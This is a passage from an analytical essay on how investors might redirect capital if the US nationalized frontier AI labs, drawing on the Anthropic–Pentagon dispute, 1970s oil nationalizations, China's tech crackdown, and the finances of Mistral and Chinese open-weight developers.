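If fundraising falters at every lab, the nationalized labs' rivals will have less money too. They might still take the lead, because the frontier is wherever the best model is, and a rival can build that model even while growing more slowly than it would have without the takeover. So jhallard could be right that the frontier would move even if most of the money did not.

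How far investors' fear spread would depend on the government's reasons. If it took over OpenAI after an accident that was plainly OpenAI's fault, investors in other labs might feel fairly safe. If it declared that no private company should own a frontier model, any company that reached the frontier would be next. Investors might still back a company with modest models, but they could not expect to keep the gains if it became the best in the world. That would push money toward application companies more than toward other American labs.

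A takeover might also make labs abroad riskier investments. Bostrom argues that rival countries would have stronger reasons to build their own AI if the United States nationalized its labs than if they could buy shares in them. Some governments would probably subsidize private labs, making them more attractive to investors. Others might take control of their labs, as the United States had. A sovereign fund might also back a domestic lab whose expected returns are too low to justify the investment, because its government wants a model that no foreign state controls.

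Companies often warn that investors will flee government interference. OpenAI told the British government that investment in AI infrastructure would flow to countries whose rules encouraged AI development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects this kind of argument. Abiri cites evidence that firms in Britain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial scheme for new financial products, raised about 15% more funding, and a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth in digital assets. He follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in attributing Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. There is reason to discount the companies' warnings, since they lose nothing by making them. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European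 Union over its AI rules, but the company stayed.

But this evidence concerns regulation, which leaves the owners in place. An investor can welcome a rule that makes profits more predictable and still avoid a government that takes them. The sandbox also helped firms that wanted to join it, unlike owners forced to sell. Abiri concedes that even regulation can be expensive if badly designed, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

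Abiri's argument applies better to the way a government carries out a takeover. In the same survey, 52% of investors named uncertainty about regulation as their top concern. If the government announced which companies it would take, paid a fair price and credibly promised to stop there, investors might see less risk in the remaining companies than they did during months of rumors and open-ended threats.

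Bostrom would rather reduce the risk before any takeover happens. He suggests spreading ownership of the labs around the world, including to politically powerful people, so that more people would oppose a seizure. Anthropic's listing has already widened its ownership. Bostrom also suggests official pledges not to nationalize the labs or tax them punitively, treaty protections, and data centers spread across several countries so that no single government could seize everything. Oil and mining companies use some of these methods in unstable countries.

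Most of these protections would be hard to establish in the United States after a takeover, because Congress can repeal its own promises and investors would have just seen the government take a lab. Bostrom says he does not have a very high level of conviction in the model. However, he intends it for any capable country, so a foreign government could offer the same protections to investors who had lost their American shares. A country that needed foreign money for its next data center would have a good reason to keep its word, though that reason might not last once the data center was finished.

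### A subsidized rival or a struggling one

A takeover would also change how much rival labs could earn. If the government kept selling Claude and ChatGPT and covered any losses from taxes, private labs would have to match its prices without that subsidy. In one of jhallard's scenarios, the government chooses a champion and competitors rush to get out. Bostrom considers a single privately owned company with official backing, which might have a low cost of capital and buy its competitors while the government restricted their access to chips. A state lab could have the same advantages. Such competition would lower the 18% return that the investor in our earlier example expects from the foreign lab. If it fell below 15%, she would not invest, however safe she thought the lab was from seizure.

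A state lab could also do badly. Much of a lab's strength lies in what its researchers know, and they can resign. jhallard expects security clearances and extra procedures to slow those who stay. Rivals would then gain customers. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as reported in Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. OpenAI told investors in October that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If both labs stopped selling to the public, customers who spend almost $120 billion a year at those rates would need another supplier, and investors would have a strong reason to back any company that could serve them.

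The government's reason for the takeover is probably the best guide to which of these would happen. A government that wanted to win a race with China would spend heavily on its lab, though it might keep the best models for itself and leave the commercial market to others. If it took over because it thought AI was dangerous, it might hold the lab back. That would make private rivals more profitable unless the government restrained them as well.

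A government that waited to nationalize would also be more likely to end up with a lab that still worked, and private competitors would find that lab harder to beat. As AI does more of the research, a lab will depend on fewer irreplaceable people, and jhallard thinks the government could then control it through a handful of executives. The labs are trying to automate their research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, describes AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan.

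### What investors did during the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave investors real government threats to react to. In February 2026, talks broke down after the company demanded assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. In March, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in government work, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

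Courts have split over the two designations. A federal court in California temporarily blocked one in March, and Judge Rita Lin struck it down on 27 August, writing that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic has challenged that ruling. In June, the government's restrictions on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models led Anthropic to switch both off for all customers.

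Investors kept funding Anthropic after the threats began, through its $65 billion round in May and its listing in November. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed the dispute and warned of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

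Anthropic's valuation after its first day on Nasdaq is some evidence against jhallard's claim that public confrontation and the loss of senior researchers would be enough to make investors lower a lab's valuation. The essay put frontier labs' valuations at about 25 times revenue. Anthropic closed that day at about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, counting employees' options, so the ratio shows no clear discount for political risk.

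But Anthropic was growing so fast that a moderate political discount would have been almost impossible to detect. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Suppose investors saw a 2% chance each year that the government would take over the company and pay them half of what their shares were worth. By the formula, their required return would rise from 15% to about 16%, and a share they meant to hold for five years would lose about 5% of its value.

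Ordinary financial news moved the price much more than that. In early October, soon after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimate to $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and lowered it again after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% in one day, according to The Paypers.

The threat was also limited, because the government tried to remove Anthropic from its supply chain but nobody proposed taking investors' shares. Amodei said the law behind one designation was too narrow to affect business unrelated to Pentagon contracts, which gave investors some reassurance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. The March injunction reduced the fear that customers outside defense would leave too, according to Semafor's *A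 US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

An investor worried about a takeover might learn more from the appeals court's reasoning. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found the Pentagon had not followed the procedures legally required before excluding a supplier, but treated this as a harmless error. If courts were equally forgiving in a takeover, legal protections would reassure investors less.

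Anthropic is also more exposed to a loss of confidence than its large cash holdings suggest. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, several times the cash it holds. It will have to pay for most of that from future revenue or new investment, so a threat that frightened both customers and investors could do far more damage than this one did. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, which will make investors' reaction to the next threat easier to see.

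### Oil companies after the 1970s

In the 1970s, Algeria, Libya, Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia took over most of the oil production that foreign companies owned there. Many of these governments paid only the book value of the equipment and nothing for the oil still in the ground. The companies responded mainly by looking for oil in countries they trusted more. BP had relied heavily on the Middle East, but by the mid-1980s it got most of its own oil from Alaska and the North Sea.

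Some of the largest investments were in American oil. A group of companies that included BP's American affiliate spent about $8 billion on a pipeline across Alaska, which opened in 1977. Shell's American subsidiary paid about $3.65 billion in 1979 for Belridge Oil, whose fields were in California. Oil companies also bought businesses in other industries. ARCO bought the copper producer Anaconda for about $700 million in 1977, Exxon paid about $1.2 billion for the motor manufacturer Reliance Electric in 1979, and Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores.

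These examples cover individual projects rather than the whole industry, and nobody can say which dollars came from compensation and which from profits. But they suggest that the companies preferred to stay in oil when they could. Most of their purchases outside oil went badly.

This kind of redirection is less likely in frontier AI than it was in oil. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 and more than doubled again by 1980, largely because of decisions and upheavals in the producing countries. High prices made expensive fields in Alaska and the North Sea worth developing. For AI investors to benefit in the same way, a takeover would have to make AI scarcer and more expensive. If a state lab sold its models cheaply, investors' other AI holdings would become less profitable.

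The oil companies lost their fields but kept most of their engineers, refineries and customers, so they could start again elsewhere. Investors such as MGX or SoftBank would come out of a takeover with money at best, while the state would have the lab and whichever researchers stayed. The oil companies could also bring their money home, because foreign governments had taken their property, but after an American takeover, American investors would see their own country as the risky place to invest.

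Governments also gained more from seizing oil fields than they would from seizing data centers. Once a company had found oil and paid for the wells, the government could take a field that would produce for decades. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a government that seized a data center would soon need someone to pay for new chips. That should make foreign governments somewhat more careful with AI investors, although a government that mainly wanted the models might not care.

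The North Sea also shows that investors can accept a state share when they know the terms. Norway generally required its state company, Statoil, to have at least half of each new license, and Britain gave its state company the right to buy 51% of the oil at market prices. Companies still invested heavily in both countries. A foreign government could probably take a stake in its national lab without deterring private investors, provided it settled the terms before they invested.

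### Venture capital after China's crackdown

China's crackdown on its technology companies involved an industry closer to AI, but it was less like nationalization because investors kept their shares. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock listing of the payments company Ant Group. In 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and barred companies that tutored schoolchildren in core subjects from making a profit. Many of the shares in these companies lost most of their value.

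Investment in Chinese startups still rose by about half in 2021, to a record of roughly $131 billion, according to the data firm Preqin. Much of the new money went to chips, biotechnology and other industries the government favored, and less went to consumer internet companies. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that the government used the crackdown to push big technology companies toward fields such as AI and driverless cars. This evidence suggests that investors who feared the state were more likely to move their money between industries than to pull it out of technology.

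Foreign investors behaved differently, though it took a year to show. American venture investment in China fell about 70%, from about $33 billion in 2021 to less than $10 billion in 2022, according to the research firm PitchBook. Venture investment worldwide fell by only about a third that year, as interest rates rose. Something specific to China must have kept Americans away. The crackdown, pandemic lockdowns and worsening relations with Washington are all possible causes.

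American investors pulled back from China in 2022, but it is hard to find their money arriving anywhere else. Some may well have switched to India, which looked like the obvious alternative, but not enough to show up in the investment totals. Indian startups raised about $39 billion in 2021, nearly four times as much as in 2020, according to the consultancy Bain. Venture investment roughly doubled worldwide that year, though, so India would have gained a good deal anyway. In 2022, investment in India fell by about a third, the same as in the rest of the world. The bitcoin miners China expelled in 2021 were easier to trace than capital, since many of them shipped their machines abroad.

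The comparison also fails because Chinese capital controls kept much of the domestic money in the country, where the government could steer it toward chips, while American investors can normally invest wherever they like. But China still had other large technology industries that the government wanted investors to fund. A US government that had just taken over the frontier labs might still encourage private investment in chips, robotics or applications, in which case the Chinese experience suggests that much of the money would stay in the country.

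SoftBank is one of the few investors exposed to both China's 2021 regulatory changes and a possible nationalization of OpenAI. In August 2021 Masayoshi Son said he would hold off on new investments in China until its rules became clearer. SoftBank later cut its new investments worldwide rather than simply moving the money to another country. It approved only about $600 million between April and June 2022, compared with more than $20 billion in the same months of 2021, mainly because its existing holdings had lost so much value. A takeover of OpenAI at a low price could also reduce the value of SoftBank's holdings and lead it to invest less everywhere.

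## Labs outside the United States and China

The foreign labs that investors could turn to after a takeover are much smaller than the American ones. The French company Mistral has raised the largest known funding round outside the United States and China. It raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, about 35 times as much, at a valuation also about 35 times Mistral's.

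Mistral could not raise nearly as much as OpenAI on those terms. To raise $10 billion by selling another seventh of the company, it would need a valuation of $70 billion, almost three times September's. At September's valuation, $10 billion would buy 29% of Mistral. The $40 billion that the fund in the earlier example had after full compensation would buy 62%, which neither the founders nor the French government would be likely to accept.

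Nationalizing the US labs might send customers to Mistral and raise its valuation, but its shares are already about as expensive relative to revenue as Anthropic's. Mint's *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet* reports that Mistral expects annual recurring revenue of more than $1 billion this year, which means investors paid roughly 24 times revenue. Anthropic traded at about 26 times revenue on its first day.

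### The labs investors could choose from

The table lists the main independent companies. The figures for Cohere and Sakana date from 2025, and both may have raised more since.

| Company | Funding round | Date | Valuation | What it builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (Paris) | About $3.5 billion | September 2026 | About $24 billion | General open-weight models |
| Ineffable Intelligence (London) | About $1.1 billion | April 2026 | About $5 billion | Systems that learn from their own experience |
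| AMI Labs (Paris) | About $1 billion | March 2026 | About $3.5 billion before the round | Models that predict how the physical world behaves |
| Cohere (Toronto) | $600 million, in two parts | August and September 2025 | About $7 billion | Language models for businesses |
| Sakana AI (Tokyo) | About $135 million | November 2025 | About $2.6 billion | Models adapted for Japan, and research on combining models |

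These rounds add up to about $6.3 billion, or 5% of OpenAI's March round. By June 2026 Mistral had raised about $4 billion in total, compared with $186 billion for OpenAI and $161 billion for Anthropic, according to PitchBook figures in ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*. Mistral had several hundred employees at the start of the year, while Anthropic has at least 5,100.

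Their models are harder to compare. AMI and Ineffable had no product on sale when investors valued them in the billions, so those valuations rest on the founders' reputations. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called its forthcoming models "very competitive". He also told the Financial Times that the new money would give Mistral compute "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have", as quoted in ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. That is a more modest goal than catching up with OpenAI. A few firms in two countries produce the most capable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on national AI capability (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

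Rich governments have backed the Gulf's own AI developers for years. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research center, released Falcon 180B in 2023. It was then among the largest open-weight models in the world, but the institute's later models were much smaller. In 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Saudi Arabia's Humain has concentrated on Arabic. None of the three has produced a model that rivals the best American ones. US limits on chip exports also held them back, so their record doesn't isolate the effect of money. But it suggests that money alone would not produce a frontier lab quickly.

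xAI's history is more encouraging. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and by early 2025 it had a model close to the frontier. But it hired experienced researchers from other American labs, and it brought gas turbines to its site in Memphis so that it did not have to wait for the electricity grid. A foreign lab with plenty of money would need its own answer to both problems.

### What money cannot buy at once

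A takeover would help foreign labs most by making customers available to them. When US restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two of its models in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. The restrictions added to European governments' existing worries about relying on American AI, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026; valuation in Singapore dollars).

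If a takeover led customers to move to Mistral 5% of the almost $120 billion a year they spend with OpenAI and Anthropic, Mistral's revenue would rise by about $6 billion, to roughly seven times what it expects this year. But Mistral would need many more servers to handle those customers, and any server used for their requests would not be available to train a better model.

Foreign labs would acquire data more slowly. Any well-funded lab can collect text from the internet and pay experts to write difficult problems, but it can't as easily buy records of how millions of people use a model at work, which help a lab find and fix the model's mistakes. The nationalized labs' records would belong to the US government. A foreign lab would gradually build up its own records as it gained customers, though Mistral might learn less from each customer than OpenAI does, because Mistral promises businesses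 that their data will stay under their control.

Neither a takeover nor the money it frees would do much to speed up electricity supply or building permits. In July 2026 a court in Grenoble suspended the permit for a 40-megawatt AI data center planned by the French company Sesterce, because the company had not done an environmental impact study. Lyon Capitale's *Drôme : le supercalculateur géant de Sesterce suspendu* notes that a final ruling could take several years. Sesterce had estimated that the first phase would cost €450 million, and more money would not have let it keep building.

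Delays are expensive because the cost of frontier AI keeps rising, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, a lab that waited two years for a data center would need between four and twelve times as much money to match the leaders as it needs today. If a takeover slowed the American labs, the cost might grow more slowly, and foreign labs would have a better chance of catching up.

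Mistral's plans give a rough idea of how much money it could use. It wants 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, according to Alliancy's *Campus AI prépare jusqu’à 3 GW de capacité de calcul*. The partners in a French data center project, discussed below, expect to spend about €50 billion on 1.4 gigawatts. At the same cost per gigawatt, Mistral's target would require about €36 billion ($41 billion), a third of OpenAI's March round. Spread over four years, that is about $10 billion a year. If all the other foreign labs together could use half as much as Mistral, which is only a guess, the total would be about $15 billion a year, compared with the roughly $335 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in 2026.

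Even this may overstate the demand for investors' money, because Mistral also borrows. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reported that Mistral had arranged an $830 million loan to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its own data center south of Paris. The 44-megawatt site was running by June, according to *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (ChatAI, 2026), which puts the number of chips at 18,000. Mistral has also committed €1.2 billion to a data center in Sweden.

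How fast Mistral plans to grow is unclear. Mensch told CNBC that the amount of compute it owns would grow "around 100% in the next five years", which The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* reported as a doubling. Doubling a 44-megawatt site would leave Mistral far short of 1 gigawatt. He may instead have meant that Mistral would eventually own all the compute it uses, since he had just said that it planned to rely fully on capacity it builds itself.

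Some of this capacity won't train Mistral's models. In July Microsoft agreed to pay several billion dollars to use part of the infrastructure that Mistral is building in Europe, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). An investor who bought Mistral shares to finance a European rival to the American labs would also be financing computing capacity for an American hyperscaler. Microsoft's payments could fund later training, however, and Mistral might keep more of the capacity for itself if nationalization of the US labs brought it more customers.

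### The campus at Fouju

Abu Dhabi's MGX is already paying for computing capacity in France. It is a shareholder in Campus AI, which plans to build eleven data centers on 90 hectares of farmland in Fouju, southeast of Paris. The other shareholders are Mistral, Nvidia and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank.

Abu Dhabi's MGX fund owns most of the campus, although French politicians present it as a step toward independence from foreign technology. Petitjean (2026), in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France's flagship “sovereign” data center project*, worked out from partly redacted company records that MGX owns 70%, Bpifrance 25%, Nvidia 4% and Mistral 1%. The shareholders' agreement is confidential, so Bpifrance may have more say than a 25% owner normally would.

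The shareholders will probably pay only part of the €50 billion. They first announced an investment of €8.5 billion, according to RCR Wireless' *AI campus initiative unites MGX, Nvidia and French partners*. Campus AI buys the land, builds the electrical and other shared infrastructure, and invests alongside data center developers, according to Eiffage's *Campus AI enters the implementation phase* (2026). So the developers, the tenants and their lenders would presumably have to provide much of the rest, including the money for chips.

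Mistral, the campus's first customer, has secured 96 megawatts to train its models and run them for customers, and this could rise to 200. The capacity should be ready in early 2028, according to ChannelNews' *Campus AI double son objectif de capacité en France à 3 GW*. In June 2026 the partners announced a second French site, which would bring the total to as much as 3 gigawatts. President Emmanuel Macron said MGX would invest €7.5 billion in the expansion. Mistral will have priority access to the added capacity.

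The partners have said little about how this priority would work. It probably means Mistral can rent space before other customers. That would be valuable if nationalization in the United States made every company in Europe look for servers at once. But Mistral would still have to pay rent, and with 1% of the shares it could not stop the other owners from leasing whatever space it did not take. Thibaud Desfossés, the MGX executive who runs Campus AI, has said the site is meant for the major cloud and AI companies in general.

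The French grid operator, RTE (2026), has agreed to supply the site in stages, with 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029. The site could eventually draw 1,400. Mistral's 200 megawatts would use most of the first stage but only a seventh of the final total. RTE had already put the project through an accelerated procedure that the government introduced in 2025, so more money probably could not bring the first stage forward by much. Extra investment could help more by buying chips to install as soon as the later stages have power.

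No data center is operating at Fouju yet. In June Campus AI hired the construction company Eiffage to build the electrical substation and shared facilities for more than €120 million. The local prefect, who represents the national government, approved the project on 29 July, according to Lautier's *Nvidia et Mistral veulent un datacenter IA géant en Seine-et-Marne*. Opponents worry about pollution, heat and the loss of farmland, and have gathered 50,000 signatures. By 9 October they had filed five legal challenges, according to Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026), a column hostile to the challenges. After the ruling against Sesterce, an opening in early 2028 seems optimistic, though Fouju has had a longer public consultation.

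### Researchers who leave

Nationalization would give foreign labs their best chance to hire experienced people. If the government bought the US labs outright, researchers would lose the shares that now give many of them a reason to stay. Those who received fair compensation could afford to resign, and some would not want to work for the government or the military. If US law allowed it, they could join or start a lab abroad, and investors would probably follow.

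Several of the companies in the table began this way. Mensch came to Mistral from Google DeepMind, and his cofounders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta. They raised €105 million within weeks of founding the company in 2023. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. David Silver, who started Ineffable, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players. Cohere and Sakana each have a founder who helped write Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

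American investors have financed such teams abroad. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led Ineffable's round, and both have backed Anthropic. Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst joined Mistral's latest round. These firms would therefore already own stakes in foreign labs if a takeover happened.

But most of these founders didn't emigrate to start their companies. Mensch, Lample and Lacroix already worked in Paris for American companies, and Silver already worked in London. Gomez, the transformer author who cofounded Cohere, is Canadian. LeCun, who had worked in New York for many years, is a better example of someone starting a company abroad, though AMI also has an office in New York. These cases are stronger evidence that American companies' foreign offices can produce new labs than that researchers would leave California.

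Researchers based in the United States who left American labs have usually started their next company there. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco and raised $2 billion in 2025. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, raised about the same amount that year for Safe Superintelligence, which divides its staff between California and Tel Aviv. After a takeover, staff who feared the government would also seize their new company would have a stronger reason to go abroad. Staff who already live abroad could change employers without moving. OpenAI and Anthropic both have researchers in London and Zurich, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

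Well-known founders can also leave after their company raises money. The Paris company H raised $220 million in 2024, and three of its five founders left within months. Two of Murati's cofounders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. An investor who lost her OpenAI shares might therefore prefer an established company like Mistral, which can replace people who leave, to a new one that depends on a few founders.

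New labs could absorb a fair amount of money without creating much frontier compute. If a takeover led twenty teams to found labs abroad and each raised $1 billion, they would raise $20 billion in total, about a sixth of OpenAI's March round. A lab that spent its whole $1 billion on data centers, at the cost per gigawatt planned for Fouju, would get about 24 megawatts, roughly half of what Mistral already has near Paris. Twenty clusters of that size in different cities would be much less useful for training one very large model than a single 480-megawatt cluster. The labs could rent compute at first, and investors might later concentrate their money on the most successful ones, but that would take time.

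### Accepting a lower return for a domestic lab

A government that wants its own lab might accept less than the commercial return assumed so far. Suppose it put $5 billion into a domestic lab that returned 8% a year when it could have earned 15% elsewhere. After ten years it would have about $11 billion instead of $20 billion. The government might think giving up that $9 billion was reasonable if Washington had just taken control of the models its hospitals and armed forces used.

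Europe has begun to spend public money this way. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, Bpifrance and the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose backers include the European Commission, invested in Mistral's latest round. The European Investment Bank's project summary, *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026), lists about €1 billion in possible funding toward a €3 billion purchase of computing equipment, though the bank was still assessing the project in July. Press reports in December 2025 described a Japanese government plan to spend about ¥1 trillion ($6 billion) over five years on domestic AI models. Samsung and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip manufacturing machines, which led Mistral's last two rounds, also want more than a financial return, because they use or plan to use Mistral's technology in their factories.

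These sums are still small beside what Gulf funds have spent on American labs. MGX bought shares in those labs even though Abu Dhabi already had G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, presumably because neither was comparable. MGX was not among the investors Mistral named in September, although the two are partners at Fouju. It seems to prefer owning the land and power a French lab needs to owning the lab itself. If Mistral fell behind, MGX could still rent the space to someone else.

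MGX also has less freedom than a government to accept a low return, because the money in its first fund came from other sovereign funds, pension funds and large institutions (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). A foreign pension fund has no reason to subsidize an Emirati lab. If Abu Dhabi wanted to subsidize one, it would have to use its own money, perhaps through Mubadala, which manages about $385 billion.

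A takeover would weaken the argument from past purchases, because investors could no longer buy the American shares they preferred. A domestic lab would compete only with their remaining options. If Abu Dhabi invested 5% of Mubadala's assets in such a lab, the lab would have about $19 billion to spend, more than five times what Mistral raised in September. Abu Dhabi would still have to persuade researchers to move there.

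Abu Dhabi might also decide that it doesn't need its own lab, as long as a nationalized OpenAI kept its commitments in the emirate. G42 is building a large data center campus there for OpenAI, and in November OpenAI signed four more agreements with government bodies and companies in Abu Dhabi, according to Gulf News. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most governments can keep pace with the leaders in training frontier models, and think controlling the computers that run models is a more realistic goal. A government that took this advice could spend its money on data centers and use models trained by others.

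## Open-weight developers, applications and US firms left private

Anyone can download an open-weight model, often without paying its developer. Customers who had just lost access to a nationalized American lab's models would welcome that. Investors have more reason to hesitate, because the developer spends their money on a model and then gives it away.

### How an open-weight developer earns money

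Most customers still pay somebody to run the model for them. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Analysts cited in Business Standard's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* expect few customers to run it on their own machines, because the computing would cost too much. Moonshot therefore hosts its models and charges other companies to use them in their software. These charges brought in more than 70% of its revenue in June, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*.

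But any company with enough servers can host the same model, and it doesn't have to recover the cost of training. Moonshot tries to recover some of that cost through K3's license. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, found seven providers already selling K3 on the day its weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot has also asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from hosting it. Those talks were at an early stage when Reuters reported them, and the companies had not agreed on how to measure customers' use of the model.

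An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that when a developer is short of chips, publishing its weights lets other companies' servers handle customers it could not serve itself.

A developer can also keep its best model closed and charge for access, though the more it earns this way, the more it resembles OpenAI. Alibaba has tried offering the most advanced version of its Qwen model only on its own cloud, according to Interconnected, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

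Businesses will also pay for help installing and maintaining free software. The best-known company to make its money this way was Red Hat, which supported the Linux operating system. IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019, when Red Hat's annual revenue was a little over $3 billion. That made it a great success among open-source companies, but the price was less than 3% of OpenAI's November valuation.

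Some developers don't need their models to make money. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and profits when customers buy chips to run them or other models. Xiaomi can use its MiMo models in the phones and cars it sells. A government may also support a developer for national independence, and Chinese state companies have begun to invest in DeepSeek.

### How much capital it could repay

Suppose an investor puts $10 billion into an open-weight developer and wants 15% a year. After five years she needs about $20 billion. If the developer received 30% of what hosting companies charge for access to its model, and had half of that left after paying its staff and training its next model, the hosts would have to sell about $134 billion of access over the five years, or $27 billion a year. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $1 billion this autumn, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot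 said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. She could sell her shares sooner, but the buyer would rely on the same future profits. A developer that hosts its own model keeps the whole price but must pay for the servers.

Low prices make this harder. DeepSeek charges about an eleventh of what OpenAI charges for GPT-5.5 on input text and about a thirty-fifth on output text, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. When it released another cheap model in September, shares in its Chinese rivals MiniMax and Zhipu fell. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that some people use the term "DeepSeek death zone" for the range of prices and performance in which nobody can compete with the company.

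Schneier and Sanders observe that any frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. This leaves little time to recover the cost of training it, and during that time an open-weight developer also has to compete for customers with every company that hosts its model. Dina (2026) noted in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* that investors were backing Moonshot even though open-weight AI was losing money.

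A takeover might let open-weight developers raise their prices, especially if the state lab stopped selling to the public. But if Moonshot charged much more for K3, customers could buy it from another host or switch to DeepSeek. Part of the benefit would therefore go to whoever owned the servers.

### The Chinese labs as investments

The table covers the four leading developers that an investor could back mainly for their open-weight models. Reflection AI's figures date from 2025, and it may have raised more since.

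| Developer | Latest known funding | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Hangzhou) | About $15 billion, October 2026 | About $90 billion |
| Moonshot AI (Beijing) | $3.5 billion in July 2026, then a final private round | About $50 billion |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (Beijing) | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 | About $80 billion in June, before its shares fell |
| Reflection AI (New York) | $2 billion, October 2025 | About $8 billion |

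DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about $7.4 billion, including roughly $3 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. A second round raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). Company records list 31 new partners in the entity that holds the second-round investors' shares. They include Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom.

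These investors get no votes. In the first round they also agreed not to sell for five years. The exception was a state AI fund, which invested about $150 million directly and kept its voting rights, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. Liang told investors that he cared more about fundamental research than short-term profit. A fund such as MGX would have little influence at DeepSeek on those terms.

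DeepSeek also has little need for displaced American or Gulf money. It sought 50 billion yuan in its second round and raised twice that, and the investors named in reports are overwhelmingly Chinese. An analyst quoted in Outlook Business thinks DeepSeek has no reason to match American spending on computing while it can't buy the best American chips.

Moonshot has raised money more often. It raised more than $2 billion in May and $3.5 billion in July, against a July target of $1 billion to $2 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). These two rounds and DeepSeek's two total about $28 billion, or 8% of the $335 billion OpenAI and Anthropic raised in 2026. The size of Moonshot's final private round is unknown.

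*Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) reports a valuation of $80 billion for Zhipu. Zhipu is already publicly traded, so a foreign fund could buy shares without waiting for a funding round, but Zhipu would receive money only if it issued new shares.

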